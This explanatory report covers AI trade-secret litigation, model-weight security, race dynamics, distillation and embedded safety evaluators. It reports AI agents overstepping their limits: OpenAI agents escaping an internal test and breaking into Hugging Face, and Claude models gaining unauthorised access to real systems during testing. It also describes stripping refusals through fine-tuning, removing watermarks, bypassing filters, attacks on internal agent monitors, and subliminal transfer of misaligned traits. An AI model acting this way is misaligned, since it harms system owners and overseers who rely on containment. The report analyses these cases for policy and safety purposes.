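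In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test whether two models are related by comparing their weights directly. Training starts from random numbers, so models with separate starting points shouldn't share fine detail. Among 210 pairs drawn from 21 open models, the tests correctly identified every related pair. A thief can defeat the basic tests by rearranging the weights in ways that leave the model's answers unchanged. Another version withstands this but doesn't give an exact error rate. A rival is also unlikely to hand over its weights unless a court orders it to.

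Neither test would catch a developer that used a stolen recipe to train its own model from scratch, because that model has its own starting point and data order.

A test without a reliable error rate can lead to a dispute that nobody can settle. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei's Pangu Pro model was derived from Alibaba's Qwen, citing a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the two models' weights. Huawei denied it. The group had compared only a small set of other models, so outsiders couldn't tell how often two unrelated models would score that high.

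Distillation is harder to detect from the finished model. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, tried to identify a student model's teacher from the student's writing. Shared phrases were unreliable clues, but sentence patterns, such as the order of nouns and adjectives, worked better. However, the method can only pick from a list of candidate teachers, so the right one must be on the list. A model can also pick up another model's habits from the web, where people often post chatbots' answers. That may be why DeepSeek's V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT in December 2024.

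A developer can make its answers easier to trace with a watermark, a hidden statistical preference for certain words. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) detected training on watermarked text even when it made up only 5% of the training text, with a false-alarm probability below 1 in 100,000. A year later, in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan and colleagues completely removed the inherited watermark, either by paraphrasing the answers before training or by cancelling out the word preference when the trained model generates text. A developer is therefore likely to catch only those who train on its answers without looking for a watermark.

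### Naming the secret first

The owner has to tell the defendant which secret it accuses them of stealing. Lawyers call this identifying the secret with particularity. The defendant then knows what to answer, and the owner can't read the defendant's files, find something good and claim to have invented it.

California requires an owner that sues under state law to identify its secrets with reasonable particularity before it gets discovery about them. The federal act has no such rule. In *Quintara Biosciences v. Ruifeng Biztech* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that courts should usually wait until after some discovery to decide whether a federal plaintiff has been specific enough.

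OpenAI asked the court to dismiss Apple's suit because Apple had listed only generic categories of hardware information, according to TecnoAndroid's *Apple contro OpenAI*. Apple replied that a detailed public complaint would reveal the secrets it wanted to protect, Cult of Mac reported, and it cited a 2025 Ninth Circuit ruling, apparently *Quintara*. Apple's concern about public filings is a good reason to file a detailed list of the secrets under seal, where only the judge and OpenAI's lawyers can read it, but not a reason to delay the list.

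### Who may read the files

Courts limit what a rival learns mainly through protective orders, which control who may see each document and how they may use it. The federal court in northern California publishes a model order for trade secret and patent cases. Under it, a company can restrict its most sensitive documents to the other side's outside lawyers and independent experts, and can object to an expert before that person sees them. Judges often also deny access to a company's in-house lawyers if they advise on business decisions, because they would find it hard to disregard a rival's launch date, for example, when advising on pricing.

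The model order has stricter rules for source code. Reviewers read it in a secured room on a computer with no internet connection. They can't copy it to another device, and they can print only the limited portions they reasonably need for the case.

These rules mostly work, but people make mistakes. During Apple's patent fight with Samsung, Samsung's outside law firm failed to black out all the terms of Apple's licence with Nokia in an expert report, then posted the report where Samsung staff could read it. In 2014 a judge ordered the firm to pay about $2 million of Apple's and Nokia's legal costs, but the payment couldn't undo the disclosure.

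These rules are harder to apply in AI cases, because an expert may need to search huge datasets or run a model on the owner's equipment. In *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, a copyright case, the newspaper's experts searched OpenAI's training data on machines that OpenAI supplied. In November 2024 OpenAI engineers erased some of the experts' work, apparently by accident. They recovered much of the data, but without its folder structure and file names. Discovery can also expose customers. A year later a judge in the same litigation ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

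Protective orders limit who can see confidential files in a lawsuit, as clean teams do in takeover talks. Neither fully protects training methods, because the few experts who understand the files may later work for a competitor.

### What Apple got, and what it had to wait for

Apple asked for some discovery on a fast schedule, before the normal stage. It argued that it might otherwise wait "months or years" to question a witness while OpenAI raced to launch a device, 9to5Mac reported. OpenAI said discovery would begin soon enough (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Opposes Early Discovery In Apple Trade Secret Suit*). Judge Edward Davila granted part of the request on 13 October 2026.

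| What Apple wanted quickly | Davila's ruling |
|---|---|
| Copies of devices that the defendants' experts had already made | Granted |
| Guides, scripts, checklists and technical presentations from OpenAI's hardware interviews with Apple candidates | Granted |
| Messages since January 2026 between Liu and a colleague, Alyssa Peng, on the chat app LINE | Granted |
| Depositions (questioning under oath before trial) of Liu, Peng and OpenAI's hardware chief, Tang Tan | Granted |
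| Deposition of a fourth person | Refused for now |
| All of OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries for consumer hardware | Refused on the fast schedule and left to ordinary discovery |
| Anything involving "Apple Originated Information" | Sent back, with five days for Apple to propose a narrower definition |

Apple could also question representatives of OpenAI and io Products. The defendants had five days to produce what they had already collected and 14 days to produce the rest. The risk that logs and other traces on the devices would disappear helped persuade Davila, who called the concern "well-taken", according to Schliep (2026) in *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*.

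Apple gained access to OpenAI's hiring process but not its hardware projects, according to Infobae's *Un juez ordenó a OpenAI entregarle a Apple sus registros de contratación* (2026). Starting with hiring is sensible because interview scripts and messages can show whether information moved from Apple to OpenAI while revealing little about OpenAI's products. The research files would be better evidence of use, but they would also reveal the most to Apple's side about a future competitor. Davila thought OpenAI's complaint that Apple wanted to "rummage" through its files was "not entirely frivolous", but he noted that Apple had already given the defendants a preliminary identification of its secrets.

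The term "Apple Originated Information" was "amorphous", he wrote. Taken literally, it might cover almost anything a former Apple employee knows about making phones.

Two weeks later, after the two sides agreed on narrower requests, Davila gave Apple more access. Apple can now examine Liu's activity since 23 January 2026 on ChatGPT, Claude and two other AI tools, along with experiments on a personal Mac mini, according to TecnoAndroid's *Apple contro OpenAI, il giudice autorizza l’esame di un Mac mini*. Davila still refused fast access to a wider range of OpenAI's devices, accounts and internal investigations.

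The AI tools' logs could matter well beyond this case. An engineer who types a former employer's settings into an assistant from memory may leave a record of them. As researchers do more of their work through such tools, remembered know-how that was once nearly impossible to trace may become easier to find, provided the company keeps the logs.

On 30 November Apple asked to expand its complaint to allege at least 481 stolen secrets, which it says the fast discovery uncovered (Clough, 2026, *Apple Says Ex-VP Stole Files To Build OpenAI Hardware*). An earlier list had 104, according to Realtid's *Apple*, a Swedish news report. Apple says that Tan copied tens of thousands of files in January 2024, shortly before he left, and that Apple's cost figures later appeared in documents about OpenAI's devices. Tan has sworn that he took careful steps to clear Apple's information from his personal devices.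 The court hasn't yet approved the new complaint, and it hasn't decided whether any of the 481 items is a secret or was stolen. The trial is due to start on 19 July 2027.

Apple's list of alleged secrets grew almost fivefold after Apple had seen the other side's files, which is what the particularity rule is meant to guard against. The growth looks less suspicious because Apple says many of the new items come from its own documents, which it can date. The alleged use of cost figures also matters more than the number of secrets listed, since a plaintiff can easily split one file into several secrets.

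### xAI's request for OpenAI's source code

In August 2025 xAI and its sister company X filed an antitrust suit against Apple and OpenAI in Texas, claiming that building ChatGPT into the iPhone had unlawfully shut out xAI's chatbot, Grok. In January 2026 they asked the court to make OpenAI hand over its source code. They said they needed it to answer any defence that Apple couldn't technically have added Grok or several chatbots at once.

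OpenAI had already produced technical details of the interfaces that connect ChatGPT to other software. It also offered to agree that neither side would use source code as evidence, or to give up any argument that its code made adding Grok infeasible. xAI and X accepted neither compromise.

Magistrate Judge Hal Ray refused the request on 22 January. He found the code irrelevant to whether Apple had unlawfully excluded Grok (US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, *Order*, 2026). Even if it had been relevant, he wrote, the plaintiffs should first have tried to get the information without such sensitive material. He added that the code "certainly would be of great interest to Plaintiffs".

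xAI's refusal of the compromises is the most suspicious part, because the second one would have removed the stated reason for seeing the code. It doesn't prove that xAI wanted the code for its engineers. The request also had value as pressure, since Ray saw it as forcing OpenAI to choose between giving up its most sensitive information and admitting that Apple could have added Grok.

The suit has exposed Musk's side too. MacTech (2026) reported that another judge, Mark Pittman, later upheld a ruling that Musk's emails at Tesla and SpaceX were open to discovery. When Apple settled with Musk's companies, OpenAI demanded to see the terms. Pittman's court had Apple and SpaceXAI submit the settlement for private review (Law360's *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms*), then ruled that OpenAI couldn't see it because it wasn't relevant to the case against OpenAI (Law360's *OpenAI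 Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*).

### Do rivals sue to see files, or do strict rules protect thieves?

OpenAI has called Musk's lawsuits "lawfare" (Mekelburg, 2025, *OpenAI, Apple lose bid to toss Elon Musk xAI suit over competition*). Some evidence suggests that his companies ask for more than they need. South Korea rejected their request for documents from the app Kakao as too broad, according to 9to5Mac. The companies also wanted to search the records of Jan Leike, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI the month before it announced the Apple deal. But Pittman had refused to dismiss the antitrust suit, so it was more than an excuse to ask for files.

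A lawsuit is a slow and unreliable way to steal training methods. Only outside lawyers and experts read the most valuable files, the judge can refuse a request for evidence, and the plaintiff has to open its own records. The plaintiff's engineers would learn more if it hired one good researcher. A company suing a rival in bad faith has better reasons than the hope of seeing its code. The suit can run up the rival's legal costs, expose embarrassing emails, take up its executives' time and reveal roughly what it is building.

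The opposite complaint, that strict pleading rules protect thieves, is harder to test because court records don't include thefts that nobody could plead. Propel, the small fuel company, won using its buyer's internal emails and spreadsheets, most of which it could hardly have seen without suing. Apple says discovery revealed far more copying than it had known about. If a judge had dismissed either case at the start for lack of proof of use, that evidence would probably have stayed hidden.

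But both companies had more than a suspicion, because each could point to something its rival had allegedly done. The current rule is hardest on an owner when someone leaves with its know-how in their memory. A looser rule would help that owner, but only by letting many others search a competitor's records on suspicion alone.

Davila's approach seems better than either extreme. A court can start with narrow records of how information moved, and open the research files only if those records justify it. In a dispute over a training method, the court could also appoint a neutral expert, which federal judges already have the power to do. The secret's owner would file a sealed list of its settings and failed experiments, and the expert would compare the list with the rival's logs from an agreed period. Each side would learn only which items matched and when they first appeared. Both companies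 would still have to trust the expert, and the comparison would find nothing if the rival had kept no record of why it chose a setting.

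## What does a leak do to safety?

Courts treat a stolen secret as a loss to the company that owned it, but a leak can also hurt people outside both companies, for example if criminals obtain a model that its developer withheld because it was too good at hacking. The effect on safety depends on what leaks, and some leaks make people safer. Stolen weights can put a dangerous model beyond its developer's control, while a stolen training method mainly helps a rival catch up, which leaves the leader less time for testing.

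### A copy that nobody can switch off

A developer that hosts its own model can watch how customers use it, block dangerous requests with separate filters, ban accounts and withdraw the model. Someone who steals the weights escapes all of these controls. The stolen model will still be trained to refuse harmful requests, but the thief can undo that with further training. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 2-Chat, whose weights are public, using one graphics chip and less than $200. The largest version then refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in two tests. Retraining a frontier model would cost more, but still only a small fraction of what its developer spent on it.

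The theft of a model weakens its developer's power to withdraw it, because the developer cannot switch off the stolen copy. Anthropic used this power with Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. In April 2026 it gave Mythos to a limited group of organisations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. On 12 June the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic disabled Mythos and a related model, Fable 5, within hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early testers, including Cisco, kept their preview access, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost it. The order may have been unwise, since it also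 shut out defenders, but Anthropic was able to carry it out because it still controlled access to the models.

A model without safeguards can also do damage that nobody intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for a test, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

A rival developer that stole weights would probably be less reckless with them than a criminal, because it has customers to lose and would have to hide the copy. But the theft would still create a second copy that someone else could steal. If each company's copy has an independent 5% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.95², or about 9.8%. The chance would be higher if the thief guarded its copy less well than the owner did.

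The extra danger from a leak lasts only until anyone can download an equally capable open-weight model, which takes roughly four to seven months by the estimates given earlier. That is long enough to matter in cybersecurity. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic says Mythos found more than 10,000 serious software flaws between April and late May. A thief with a copy of the model in April could have found many of the same flaws before the software's owners fixed them.

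### How well do developers guard their weights?

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues examined this problem for RAND in 2024, and later work has used their terms. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the study, counts 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights. The study also defines five security levels, which RAND later used as the model for its levels for training methods. According to *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the original levels range from Level 1, which stops only amateurs, to Level 5, which is for a developer that a state has made a priority target.

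As with training methods, outsiders don't know which level any developer has reached. The speaker in the talk claimed that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' own machines, but expected developers to keep them inside data centres in future. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets requirements for the top level, appeared only in May 2026, so probably no one fully meets that level yet.

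One authorised break-in gives some idea of current security. In October 2026 Cathedral, a start-up that does cyber work for the US military and government, entered Anthropic's internal systems under a programme that pays outsiders to find security flaws. Its human researchers had failed for several days before its AI agents got in through third-party business software in less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Anthropic said its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access the same day. RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили захист за 12 годин* adds that the vulnerable software stayed off until its makers confirmed the fix.

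Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about what was exposed. Cathedral says its agents could reach meeting transcripts, salaries and internal messages, including some about advanced models. *Hackeo a Anthropic* (Big Bang News, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges access to a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems but has not confirmed Cathedral's list. Cathedral sells cybersecurity, so it benefits if the breach seems serious, whereas Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and had an interest in playing it down.

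Anthropic says Cathedral never reached its source code or weights. If that is right, the case is fairly reassuring about weights but much less so about methods, because a single chat message can reveal one. At OpenAI, researchers from the firm Hacktron AI got into internal systems in July and received a reward for it, according to Big Bang News, which cites The Washington Post.

Weights have also leaked through people who had permission to use them. Meta gave its first Llama model to selected researchers in early 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. A year later the French developer Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older model. Strong security at the developer's own data centre would not have prevented either leak.

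### A shorter lead and less time to test

A leak that helps a competitor catch up can make the leader less careful even if the stolen information is harmless in itself. The best-known model of this effect is from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each has two numbers:

- capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum µ
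- safety *s*, which the team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety)

A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow the team down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

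When every team knows the others' capabilities, only the leader's margin over the second team matters. Call it Δ. The leader's safety is then:

*s* = Δ ÷ *e* if Δ is smaller than *e*, and otherwise 1

The formula comes from the second team's choice. To win, it has to cut its safety to just below *s* − Δ, and winning that way is worth *s* − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*) × *s*. The leader is therefore safe from a challenge as long as *s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*) × *s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ ÷ *e*.

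Suppose enmity is 0.5 and a leak halves the leader's margin from 0.4 to 0.2.

| | Before the leak | After the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's safety | 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 | 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Value to the second team of winning | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Value to the second team of losing | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 |
| Chance of disaster | 20% | 60% |

If the leader kept its safety at 0.8 after the leak, the second team could win with a safety of just under 0.6. Winning that way would be worth more to the second team than the 0.4 it could expect from losing, so the leader has to cut its precautions to stay ahead.

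In the model, a leak that shrinks the lead from 1 to 0.6 does no harm at this level of enmity, because the leader can still maintain complete safety. If the leader steals from the second team, the lead grows and the risk falls, although that theft is just as illegal as stealing from the leader.

The 60% figure comes from a simplified model and isn't a literal estimate. The model assumes a single race, whereas real developers release a new model every few months and can regain a lost lead. It also leaves out customers, courts and regulators, any of which can punish a careless release. And some safety work improves the product, so it doesn't always slow a company down. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. A developer whose seven-week lead shrinks to four weeks after a leak has a stronger reason to drop a month-long test.

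### Does it help to know where rivals stand?

Some leaks reveal how far a company has got without helping anyone else to catch up, for example when a test result or a launch date gets out. Armstrong and colleagues found that this kind of information usually raises the risk too. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (µ) | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
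|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row, but real companies know a good deal about themselves, so the last two columns matter more. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the risks, and a reckless team can win only if all the others are weak too. When every team knows every other team's capability as well, even a strong leader takes risks if the second team is close behind.

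The first row is an exception to the rule that more information reduces safety. When enmity is low and skill matters much less than risk-taking, teams are safer knowing about each other than knowing only about themselves.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later qualified the finding further. They dropped the rule that the highest score always wins, so a small lead only improves a team's chances. In their model, news about rivals raises the risk when teams discover that they are close together and lowers it when they discover that one of them is far ahead. This fits the AI industry better than a blanket warning against information, but it still suggests that such news raises the risk while the leading developers are as close as they were in late 2026.

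The first model also suggests that a theft raises the risk of disaster less if the leader doesn't notice it. If the leader in the worked example still believes its margin is 0.4, it keeps its safety at 0.8. The second team then wins with safety just under 0.6, and the chance of disaster is about 40% instead of 60%. The leader would still want to know about the theft, because it has lost the race. Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss this case.

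### What a distilled model fails to learn

A competitor that trains on another model's answers may pick up its skills without its restraint. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. The conditions seem favourable to passing on restraint, because that was what they were trying to do. They sent OpenAI's o1-mini about 28,000 prompts in ten languages, all meant to draw out harmful answers. They then trained three small open models on its replies and tested those models on 3,150 new prompts.

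| Model | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (the teacher) | 3.1% | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% |

The change for Llama was too small to rule out chance, but the other two models clearly became less safe. All three also got worse at school mathematics, so the training damaged more than their refusals.

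About a third of o1-mini's replies carefully discussed a sensitive subject instead of simply refusing. A small student may have learned from these that the subject was acceptable without learning the teacher's limits on discussing it. When the researchers removed such replies from the training set, the damage shrank and in some cases reversed.

Ordinary distillation can have a similar effect. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that students from several model families complied with more harmful requests after learning harmless tasks from a teacher. *DART* (2026), which trained a model to judge when treating demographic groups differently is justified, found that the student learned the teacher's reasoning but not the limits that kept the teacher's answers safe. Training on harmless tasks is closer to what a commercial distiller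 would do, since a company that wants a better coding model has little reason to collect refusals.

The results are mixed. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), a distilled DeepSeek model became 25.3% safer after training on data from a Qwen model, though its reasoning suffered. *SafeSteer* (2026) deliberately transferred refusals from a teacher model that also refused nearly all harmless requests. The student models learned to refuse harmful requests without becoming overcautious.

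So distillation doesn't inevitably make a model unsafe, and a developer can add its own safety training afterwards. The more realistic worry is that a company acquires a capability before doing the safety work that the original developer did alongside it. These experiments can't show how often that happens, because they used small models and none tested a product that a competitor had distilled from Claude or ChatGPT.

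### Traits hidden in numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can inherit a teacher model's traits from data that seems unrelated to them, which they called subliminal learning. In the standard experiment, researchers give a teacher a preference for an animal, such as cats, and have it write lists of numbers. They delete anything that isn't a number and train a student on the rest. The student then names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes that worse traits, including misaligned behaviour, can also be passed on this way.

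Cloud's team found the effect when teacher and student came from the same base model. Their mathematical explanation is that two models with the same starting weights respond to training in similar ways, so a student that imitates the teacher on any task also becomes more like it on other tasks. If the effect always required a shared base model, hidden traits in Claude's answers would pose little risk to a competitor with its own base model.

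In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that the condition isn't strictly necessary but makes a large difference. They trained thousands of small student models on number lists and counted how many came to favour the teacher's animal more than every control model did.

| Relation between teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students |
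|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Most transfers between unrelated models were tiny, but one student with different starting weights and data order became 61 percentage points more likely to name the animal, so a developer can't dismiss the risk entirely. Richer text may also carry traits further than numbers do. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which traits crossed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects, as a commercial distiller's prompts often would.

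Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, think the effect is fragile. LoRA trains a small add-on to a model's weights, which uses less compute than training all the weights. In their experiments, the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one setting, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 13% when it had none, close to the 9% before training. Tang and colleagues dispute the point about LoRA because they found transfer after training all the weights of a small model.

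On present evidence, hidden traits are mostly a problem for a company that distils its own models, or for two companies that start from the same open-weight model. A thief who builds on stolen weights would inherit any hidden trait directly, without subliminal learning. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* proposes a way to look for a trait nobody has identified. The tester trains copies of one base model on several datasets from the same teacher and looks for a small change in the weights that is nearly identical each time.

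### Leaked tests and safeguards

A safety test loses its value once its prompts leak. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 50 of a test's 500 harmful prompts, a rate of 10%. If 200 of the prompts leak, including 20 of those 50, and the developer's training data teaches the model to refuse exactly those 200, it will give only 30 unsafe answers. The measured rate falls to 6%, although the model is no safer on new prompts. This can happen without cheating, because leaked prompts spread across the web and developers collect web pages as training data. A tester can guard against it by keeping some prompts private and writing new ones for each model.

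Leaked details of a safeguard can help people get around it, because someone who knows what a filter looks for can rephrase a request until it passes. Security engineers have an old rule that a system should stay safe even when its enemies know the design. That is a good aim, but the filters around AI models don't yet meet it. According to TechRadar, Anthropic rewards invited outsiders for finding ways past its safeguards, so that it learns of weaknesses before the public does.

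Leaked training methods can be dangerous in a similar way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that disclosing them could sometimes make dangerous capabilities easier to acquire. If a method lets a small group train a model that used to require a large company, the leading developers' safeguards won't restrain that group.

### What has leaked so far

The best-documented recent leaks are from Anthropic. This may only be because it attracts attention and confirms leaks when reporters ask, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's security is the worst.

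| Date | What others obtained | How | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Source code of an early version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool | Mistake in a software release | Anthropic withdrew the software and took the code down |
| March 2026 | Nearly 3,000 files, including a draft announcement of Mythos | Anthropic left them publicly accessible | The press described the model before its launch |
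| 31 March 2026 | About 500,000 lines of Claude Code | Another release mistake | People copied the code to many public sites within hours |
| April 2026 | Reportedly, use of Mythos | A contractor's systems | Anthropic opened an investigation |
| October 2026 | Some sales, personnel and IT data | Cathedral's AI agents | Anthropic cut off access the same day |

The second Claude Code leak is the most useful to competitors. The code contained no weights, but it showed how Anthropic connects its model to other software and which instructions and guardrails steer it. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company attributing the leak to "human error, not a security breach". Nolan also spoke to Roy Paz, a security researcher, who thought that details of Anthropic's internal systems could help sophisticated attackers work around its safeguards,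 though he was not describing an actual attack.

Anthropic had no practical way to take the code back. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026), the public copies were quickly bookmarked and copied tens of thousands of times. Competitors all gained access to the code at the same time, so the leak gave them an advantage over Anthropic but not over one another.

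The Mythos case is less certain. Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to the model, and Anthropic confirmed it was investigating, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. At that point the company had found no sign of a problem beyond the contractor's systems. If the report was right, the intruders could use the model but didn't have a copy, so Anthropic could still lock them out.

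### When openness makes people safer

Secrecy can also reduce safety. If one developer finds a better way to stop its model from helping with biological weapons and keeps it secret, everyone still faces the risk from other developers' models. Published work such as *SafeSteer* describes a method that any company can use, and a competitor that copies it harms nobody. Developers lose little by sharing this kind of work, unless customers choose a model mainly for its safety.

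The race model also gives developers a reason to share information. Armstrong and colleagues say that sharing discoveries could reduce enmity between teams. In the worked example, the leak cut the lead to 0.2 and the leader's safety to 0.4. If the leader had instead shared the same information, and doing so had halved enmity to 0.25, its safety would have stayed at 0.2 ÷ 0.25 = 0.8. Theft shortens the lead by the same amount but probably increases enmity.

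Some leaks have also exposed risks that a company had kept to itself. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document that permitted the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. A US senator opened an investigation. A year earlier, Vox obtained exit agreements that let OpenAI take back departing employees' shares if they refused to promise never to criticise it. OpenAI dropped the practice. Without the leak, some of the people best placed to warn about its safety work would have had a strong financial reason to stay silent.

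The leaked Mythos draft is a weaker example. The public learned from it about serious cybersecurity risks, but Anthropic had written it for publication and announced the model soon afterwards, so the leak brought the warning forward by weeks at most.

Neither the Meta document nor OpenAI's exit agreements would have helped a competitor build a better model or a criminal get past a filter. That suggests a rough way to sort confidential information, by whether it mainly helps people build models and bypass their safeguards or mainly helps people judge the models.

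| Information | Better secret or public? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a closed frontier model | Secret | Nobody can recall a copy or keep its safeguards in place |
| Methods that mainly raise capability | Mostly secret | They shorten the lead and may help dangerous groups |
| Unused test questions and details of filters | Secret, except from trusted testers | Both work less well once people know them |
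| Flaws that nobody has fixed yet | Secret until there is a fix | Attackers could use them in the meantime |
| Methods that mainly make models safer | Public | Every developer's users benefit |
| Safety test results, incidents and company rules | Public, without instructions for misuse | Outsiders need them to judge the risk |

Many methods belong in more than one row. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential way of training AI systems on human preferences. Developers have since used it to teach models to refuse harmful requests and to help turn clumsy text generators into chatbots that millions of people pay for. A company can honestly call such a method safety research when it wants credit for publishing it, or a capability secret when it would rather not publish.

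If a developer publishes test results showing that its unreleased model can break into well-defended networks, defenders get time to prepare, but every competitor also learns that such a model is possible and worth trying to match. The warning is probably still worth giving when outsiders, such as the owners of vulnerable software, can act on it. The developer can give it without revealing how it trained the model.

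## Can outsiders check safety without passing secrets to rivals?

A developer that won't publish its safety evidence can still show it to outsiders it trusts. Outside assessors used to work mostly by sending prompts to a model over the internet, which told them little about how its developer used and supervised it. An embedded evaluator instead works inside the company, with access close to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first such assessment to March 2026. In it, one person from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

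The idea gained support after July, when OpenAI's agents escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed evaluators and said they should publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman promised employee-like access at OpenAI, and the company said assessors should have "editorial independence".

### The dispute over publication

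On 13 October Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that both companies had since sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks said the companies feared that evaluators would take confidential information to competitors. One of them said the talks covered having staff watch evaluators at work and banning anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The two people said both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

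Anthropic told Reuters that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose that it made major redactions.

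The fear of leaks is reasonable. An evaluator who spends months around a developer's training runs may learn much of what a departing researcher knows, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that people who review several developers could pass on know-how unintentionally. But controlling what an evaluator reports doesn't change what the evaluator remembers. Observers and limits on working for competitors address that problem more directly, without reducing what the public learns.

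### What the evaluators got

Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture stayed off limits, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Boero (2026) reports in the French news article *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, and that METR separates the team from its other staff.

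Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question the redactions without revealing what they cover. Newer evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish.

OpenAI took a month longer, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four research groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out tighter terms than METR's at Anthropic.

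| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models and selected safety tests |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions | Its own conclusions, but OpenAI can redact the evidence | Editorial control, but nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

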